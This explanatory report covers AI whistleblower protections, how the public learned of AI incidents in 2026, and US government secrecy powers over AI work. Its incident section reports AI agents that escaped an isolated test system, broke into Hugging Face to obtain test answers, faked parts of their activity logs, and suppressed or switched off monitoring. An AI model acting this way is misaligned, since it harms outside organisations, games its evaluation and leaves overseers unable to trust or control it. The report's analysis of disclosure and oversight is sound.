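Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court for a quick order to stop it. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the developer helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Employees who win can also recover legal fees, and developers can't use contracts or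 policies to block protected disclosures. Luskin complains that the act doesn't spell out back pay or damages, and expects lawsuits over what courts may award. LawAI is less worried because it reads SB 53 as carrying over the existing remedies in California's Labor Code, including damages.

California's labour regulator can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, while the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules is $1 million. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so a lawsuit by the employee is the greater deterrent.

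SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't cover contractors, consultants or outside auditors. LawAI considers this a serious omission, since frontier companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models. Luskin argues that the law's narrow definitions will make lawsuits long and expensive. LawAI also sees an advantage in covering a narrower group of employees, because people who manage these risks for a living are well placed to judge them and their reports should be better informed. That argument doesn't justify leaving out outside evaluators, who often have the same expertise.

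It is also unclear whether anyone would act on an employee's warning, even if she keeps her job. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so workers in New York must rely on the state's general labour law, which is stronger than SB 53 in some respects. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects reports of legal violations to public bodies, which should include reports to DIGIT that a developer has broken the RAISE Act.

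### A warning about weak security

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. He warned that the company was guarding its secrets too loosely. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he and the company disagree about why.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important algorithms. He said that he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and that the company's human resources department then formally warned him for doing so.

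According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking. He had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for highly capable AI, for their comments. He said he had removed sensitive material first, and that sharing documents this way was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of giving him another warning.

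OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because they haven't seen the memo or the company's records of the decision. In a retaliation lawsuit, a court could order the company to produce both.

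SB 53 would give Aschenbrenner some protection today. A developer's framework must explain how it secures the weights of unreleased models, so an employee who reasonably believed that the company was breaking that part of its framework could report it. The statute doesn't require the framework to cover the theft of algorithms, which also worried him. It also doesn't protect sending a document to outside researchers, which was the official reason he was fired. He has since argued publicly for much tighter secrecy around American AI research.

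### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem, one of which is weak security.

An "AI security vulnerability" is any failure or lapse in security that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire the most advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The definition does not require an actual theft. The security concerns in Aschenbrenner's memo would fit it well.

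The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would cover legal but dangerous conduct, the kind that worried the signatories of the Right to Warn letter. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

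S. 1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. Like California's law, the bill would not protect reports to the press.

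Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme for people who expose securities fraud.

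Under the bill, no contract could waive a worker's whistleblower rights, and no company could make a worker go through private arbitration before seeking relief. If the bill had been law, OpenAI's exit agreement could not have stopped Kokotajlo from reporting a dangerous model to Congress. It might still have stopped him from criticising the company publicly, because the bill protects only reports to its listed recipients.

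The text does not mention classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", so a worker who illegally revealed classified material could not rely on it.

The bill's supporters want several changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Under this wording, a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. That would bring the bill closer to the law for federal employees, which courts have interpreted for decades.

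They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As it stands, a researcher who reported that a developer had broken its SB 53 framework would have no federal protection unless the same conduct fitted one of the bill's other categories. On a plain reading, the bill would also not protect a researcher at an independent organisation that tests frontier models if she discovered that a developer had hidden a bad result and the developer retaliated, because she works for the testing organisation and has no contract of her own with the developer.

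The bill provides for double back pay, but Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. At an AI company, that equity can be worth far more than a salary, so they want the bill to mention it explicitly. They also want to protect workers' immigration status, since an employee whose visa depends on their employer could lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job.

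Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. It has backers in both parties and a companion bill in the House, and 22 organisations wrote to the responsible Senate committee to support it. Grassley said in June 2025 that AI whistleblowers had already come to him, as Schweller (2025) reported in *Senator*. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

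In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

A second route through the House is also slow. In June 2026, two representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. They put its safety rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the two, said that Congress could combine the pieces for a vote in December.

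In May 2026, the Senate passed a whistleblower bill for employees of government contractors by unanimous consent (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill aims to protect them when a federal employee orders the reprisal. This could matter to AI companies that work for the government, because an official who wanted to silence one of their employees might ask the company to do it.

### Departures, dismissals and company policies

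In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As with Aschenbrenner, outsiders have two conflicting accounts and little evidence to choose between them. To deal with this, Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can rebut the presumption with evidence.

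Other employees resign before they speak. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The warning added to the pressure on Congress to act. A former employee who offers only an opinion runs less legal risk than one who publishes an internal test result, but outsiders can check the test result much more easily. Confidentiality agreements therefore make public warnings more general and keep the evidence for them inside the company.

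Campaigners also want companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, so that employees know their rights before they need them and outsiders can compare the rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative launched a campaign for this in 2025. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, assessed seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. SB 53 has since required large developers to run an internal reporting channel and tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their policies.

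### European protection

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously to its AI Office.

The directive covers more people than either SB 53 or S. 1792. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower. LawAI considers the protection of relatives especially relevant to the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

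It also protects some disclosures to the public. Workers may go public after reporting to the authorities and receiving no appropriate response within the time limit, normally three months. They may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. These rules come close to the fourth principle in the Right to Warn letter.

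The protection still depends on a suspected breach of the AI Act. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who believes a company is ignoring such a risk can often report a breach. The directive takes effect through national laws, so it is most useful to staff employed in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer. The directive also leaves in place laws that protect classified information, so it creates no right to reveal state secrets.

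## How did the public learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, models from several AI companies broke into other people's computer systems. The public learned of these incidents from a victim, the companies, journalists and a state lawsuit. None of the incidents appears to have become public through the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test system and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop the models from hacking. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July. It lasted about two and a half days.

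Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out. On 16 July it published an account of the attack and said it had informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the effects of the attack, found signs of an intrusion in its own network on 19 July, and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers.

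The public learned of the attack after five days and of OpenAI's role after ten. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, so most of the delay came from the company not knowing what its agents had done. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, 51 to 81 days before its announcement.

Even without Hugging Face's public statement, OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion, since its own investigation had already found the stolen credentials. But the statement meant that OpenAI could no longer choose whether the public heard of the attack. A victim with weaker defences might not have noticed the intrusion, and another might have kept quiet to protect its reputation.

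More details came out over the next five weeks. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. On 5 August it told a security conference about the message board that its agents had used to coordinate. On the same day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the government and the companies were working on secret safety measures.

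On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked them to write. OpenAI limited the period they could examine, which Fortune (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July and Mission Local as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their analysis is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't establish what OpenAI's managers knew or whether they should have acted sooner.

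### How long other incidents took to come out

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests began in April, so the public learned of the earliest one three to four months later. Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorised access to those of another organisation.

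In September, a Reuters investigation linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had taken over a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, although the company had by then published its technical report on Hugging Face.

California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

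The table compares these cases. A dash marks a date that the published accounts named above do not give.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it first | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July; irregular activity seen in May | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Victim | 5 (attack); 10 (OpenAI's role) |
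| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | — | — | 30 July | Company | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Meta's breach | — | — | — | Between late July and September | Company | — |
| OpenAI agents, German website | May | — | — | September | Press | More than 90 |
| OpenAI models, Australian government websites | June | — | — | By 16 November | — | At most 168 |
| All of OpenAI's losses of control in testing, over 80 | — | — | Before 16 November | 16 November (the total) | State government | — |

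The Hugging Face attack became public fastest, and it is the only incident in the table that a victim is known to have disclosed first. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

A long delay doesn't prove that a company hid an incident. Anthropic may have discovered the April breaches only in July, when the Hugging Face case gave every developer a reason to search its old records. Outsiders can't tell slow detection from slow disclosure unless they know when the company found out, and companies rarely publish that date.

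On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing AI incidents and said it would lean towards transparency even when unsure how much an incident mattered. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

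This is clearly right for most of the definition. The agents did escape their developer's control and attack another company without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind of behaviour the statute associates with catastrophic risk. But nobody reported a death or an injury, and the known harm fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The incident may be reportable under California law even without harm if the agents deceived their developer. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception covers tests meant to elicit deception, and it may not apply because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The exception better fits an April experiment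 in which an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its models were pursuing a narrow goal, getting the answers to a test. A regulator could reply that about 700 agents had joined an attack that nobody ordered. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so his office may not have known about the faked logs. His answer therefore doesn't settle how the statute applies.

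The other cases seem further from meeting the definition. Mission Local concludes that SB 53 did not cover the German website or the breaches at Anthropic and Meta, and the allegation about the Australian websites concerns access to data, not injury.

In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this in ordinary use, the exception for tests would not apply, and OpenAI might have had to report it.

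Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the state, because incident reports are confidential. KQED and Mission Local both looked at how the state's law, SB 53, handled the attack, and neither mentions a report filed by any developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The state's first anonymised summary, due from 1 January 2027, may show whether it has received any reports.

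Legislators deliberately narrowed the reporting duty. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists, among the bill's late changes, limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

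### What California learned by investigating

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, obtained information that the reporting system had not made public. His office investigated OpenAI, subpoenaed it in October, and sued it in a San Francisco court on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

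IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the total does not show how many affected outsiders.

Bonta claims that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" even from his office, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

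OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, and would continue to do so.

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance. He did not sue under SB 53's own penalty clause. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although it could count them differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter far more to the company.

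### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own safety rules

A watchdog group called the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own published safety frameworks.

The first complaint came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules, required models with this rating to have safeguards against acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

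OpenAI said that it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests indicated GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

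The dispute is about who gets to interpret an unclear promise. If a developer can explain after the fact what its framework meant, its duty to follow the framework weakens. But penalizing every loose phrase would strengthen the incentive SB 53 already gives developers to promise less. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The second complaint, in September, concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company had published in May. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published its ratings under these tiers for the preview or full release of GPT-5.6, or for GPT-6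 Astra.

OpenAI answered that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices met legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had exposed. OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing the ratings, and the Attorney General could check by asking for its internal records.

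### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

The known incidents are not a fair sample, because they leave out the ones that companies have kept secret. This affects the delays most. An incident from April that was still secret in early December would have been hidden for more than 200 days, but it would not count toward the average. The real delays are therefore probably longer than those in the table.

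The sample also can't show which company is most careless. OpenAI appears most often, but it has also faced the closest scrutiny from researchers, journalists and state lawyers. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no incidents, and Meta disclosed its own within weeks.

The cases show that a company can know of many more incidents than the public does, and that SB 53 did not require a report of a serious attack on another company. They can't show how well each channel works in general, because nobody knows how many incidents each one missed.

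### Proposals for wider reporting

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face attack well. But the quoted passage covers monitoring, and unless the law also required developers to report what they found, the state could still be unaware of such an attack.

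Others want governments to receive more information. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California still needs to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The coalition says OpenAI "released" the experimental model involved in the attack, but OpenAI says it was a research prototype that it never intended to release. If OpenAI is right, SB 53 would never have required a transparency report for the model.

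Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records after the attack but had little success, according to Mission Local. They may have more leverage from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party House caucus also intends to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen and inform Congress's response.

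Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier model safety, to expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author, Representative Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

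## What powers does the US government have to make AI work secret?

The federal government has several powers to keep information secret, but none of them lets officials classify whatever a private AI company discovers. Each covers a particular kind of information or depends on the company's dealings with the government.

| Power | What it covers | Who invokes it | Does it reach privately developed AI? |
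|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | Information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | Officials with authority to classify | Only work done for the government |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Applies automatically; the Department of Energy runs the system | Yes, but only for nuclear information |
| Patent secrecy orders | Inventions in patent applications | The Commissioner for Patents, when a defence agency asks | Yes, if the company applies for a patent |
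| Export controls | Unpublished technology, software and goods | The Commerce Department | Yes in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds |
| Contracts and clearances | Whatever the company agrees to | The agency that buys the work | Yes, with the company's consent |
| Defense Production Act | Industrial production and information about it | The president and the agencies he chooses | It can make companies report; its power to silence them is doubtful |

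### Classification by executive order

Most official secrets rest on a presidential order, not a statute. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an official can classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify, from the president or by delegation.
2. The information is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government.
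3. It concerns a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence, or science and technology that relates to national security.
4. The official expects that unauthorised release would damage national security, and can describe the damage.

Information is Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

The second condition prevents the government from classifying most private AI research. If engineers find a better training method with their company's money, they produce it for the company, so officials can't classify it. The word "control" doesn't change this, because the order defines it as an agency's authority to regulate access to information that the agency originated. When a developer lends a model to an agency for testing, the agency can classify its own methods and findings, but the developer should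 remain free to publish what it learned by itself, unless it has agreed otherwise.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, as nuclear officials did in the 1940s. A president could rewrite these rules without Congress's approval. But an executive order mainly binds the executive branch, and contractors follow the rules largely because they have signed agreements to do so. A president would probably need a new law to silence a company that had signed no such agreement.

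### Nuclear information and tests of AI models

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, gives the government its strongest power over private research. Its Restricted Data category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. People call this information "born secret" because the restrictions apply from the moment someone produces it, even if nobody marks it.

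Information can be Restricted Data no matter who paid for the work. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium. A chatbot that worked out a bomb design from public sources might also produce Restricted Data, although no court has considered the question. The category covers only nuclear subjects, so it doesn't include a method for training a better coding model.

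The act already limits what developers can publish about safety. Since February 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, to find out whether its models could help someone build one. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic said it does not publish the results. The NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic doesn't see everything the government learns about its models.

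OpenAI took a different approach with its o1 model in December 2024, testing the model's nuclear knowledge without classified information or Restricted Data and publishing the results. It acknowledged that not using this information limited its ability to assess some steps in building a weapon. Developers therefore have to accept a weaker test if they want to make it public.

Some results of secret work can still be published. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter, built with the NNSA, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA supplied indicators of risk, which Anthropic used to write artificial test conversations. The filter sorted about 96% of these conversations correctly in preliminary tests, but outsiders can't check the indicators behind that figure.

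The risk summaries that SB 53 requires don't fill this gap, because a developer can redact the nuclear part and can't summarise details the NNSA never gave it.

### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order can cover an invention that the government neither owns nor funded. It lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation, but they face up to two years in prison if they disclose the invention.

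Just over 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. In 1978 the NSA prompted one against George Davida, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after he and the university objected.

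The Invention Secrecy Act has little effect on frontier AI because it applies only when someone files for a patent. Developers mostly protect their training methods as trade secrets, which they never have to show to the Patent Office.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. It can also treat the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

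The export regulations generally do not cover information that its owner has made freely available to the public, so a developer can normally post a safety report online without a licence. It might need a licence to send controlled, unpublished technical details to a foreign regulator, such as the European AI Office, or to discuss them with a foreign engineer in its own office. Export controls are better suited to keeping information from foreigners than from the American public.

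In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it. The bureau formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a set of chip restrictions scheduled for publication on 19 November. By then the Commerce Department had used other export powers against one company's models.

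### How the government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not mention. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to the two models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too.

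Lutnick gave no reason for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from certain hacking tasks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to an Amazon researcher and says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice.

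The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it. A company could keep such a letter secret and withdraw a model without explanation, and its customers would be unlikely to find out why.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

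National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lawyers at Mayer Brown set out several doubts about its legality in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

- The law covers technology necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify the item.
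- Customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

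The lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but they object to the order's scope.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the conditions in his letter, under which Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. These conditions gave federal officials more information but included no commitment to tell the public more.

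One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order. Because Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful, and the department could send a similar letter to another company.

Officials also got OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 by request, without such an order. OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman wrote that he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

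### Contracts and security clearances

A company that wants classified work must first obtain a facility clearance. The Defense Department checks its ownership and senior managers, and the company agrees to follow federal security rules. Employees who see classified information need clearances of their own and sign nondisclosure agreements that normally bind them for life. Work done under the contract counts as produced "for" the government, so officials can classify it even if the ideas came from the company's own engineers.

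Unclassified contracts can also require secrecy. A common clause in defence contracts forbids the contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract without written approval, except for information already in the public domain and certain basic research. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gave it an opportunity to negotiate such terms with the leading developers.

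Courts enforce promises of secrecy strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over all his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review. Snepp lost because he had broken his agreement, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

Contracts are the government's most dependable way to keep private companies' AI work secret, because a company that has agreed to the terms has little basis for challenging them. A contract can also trigger SB 53's exception for federal contracts. A developer can still refuse the work, but it would lose the government as a customer.

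### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and require companies to supply information about their industry. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. California later adopted the order's computing threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

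The act limits what the government can publish from the confidential business information it collects this way, but it doesn't stop the company from giving the same information to a state or a journalist. A president might try to use the priority power to impose a contract with secrecy terms on an unwilling developer, but that would be a new use of the act and would almost certainly end up in court. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

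### What the First Amendment prevents

The Constitution makes it hard for the government to block a publication in advance through an order known as a prior restraint. In 1971 the New York Times and the Washington Post began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure would have to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to justify one. Several justices left open the possibility of prosecuting a newspaper after publication.

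Eight years later, the government had more success in a case about technical information. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had used public sources and interviews to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works for The Progressive, a small Wisconsin magazine. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of how he had learned it. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He reasoned that blocking the article by mistake would damage free speech, but allowing it by mistake might contribute to a nuclear war.

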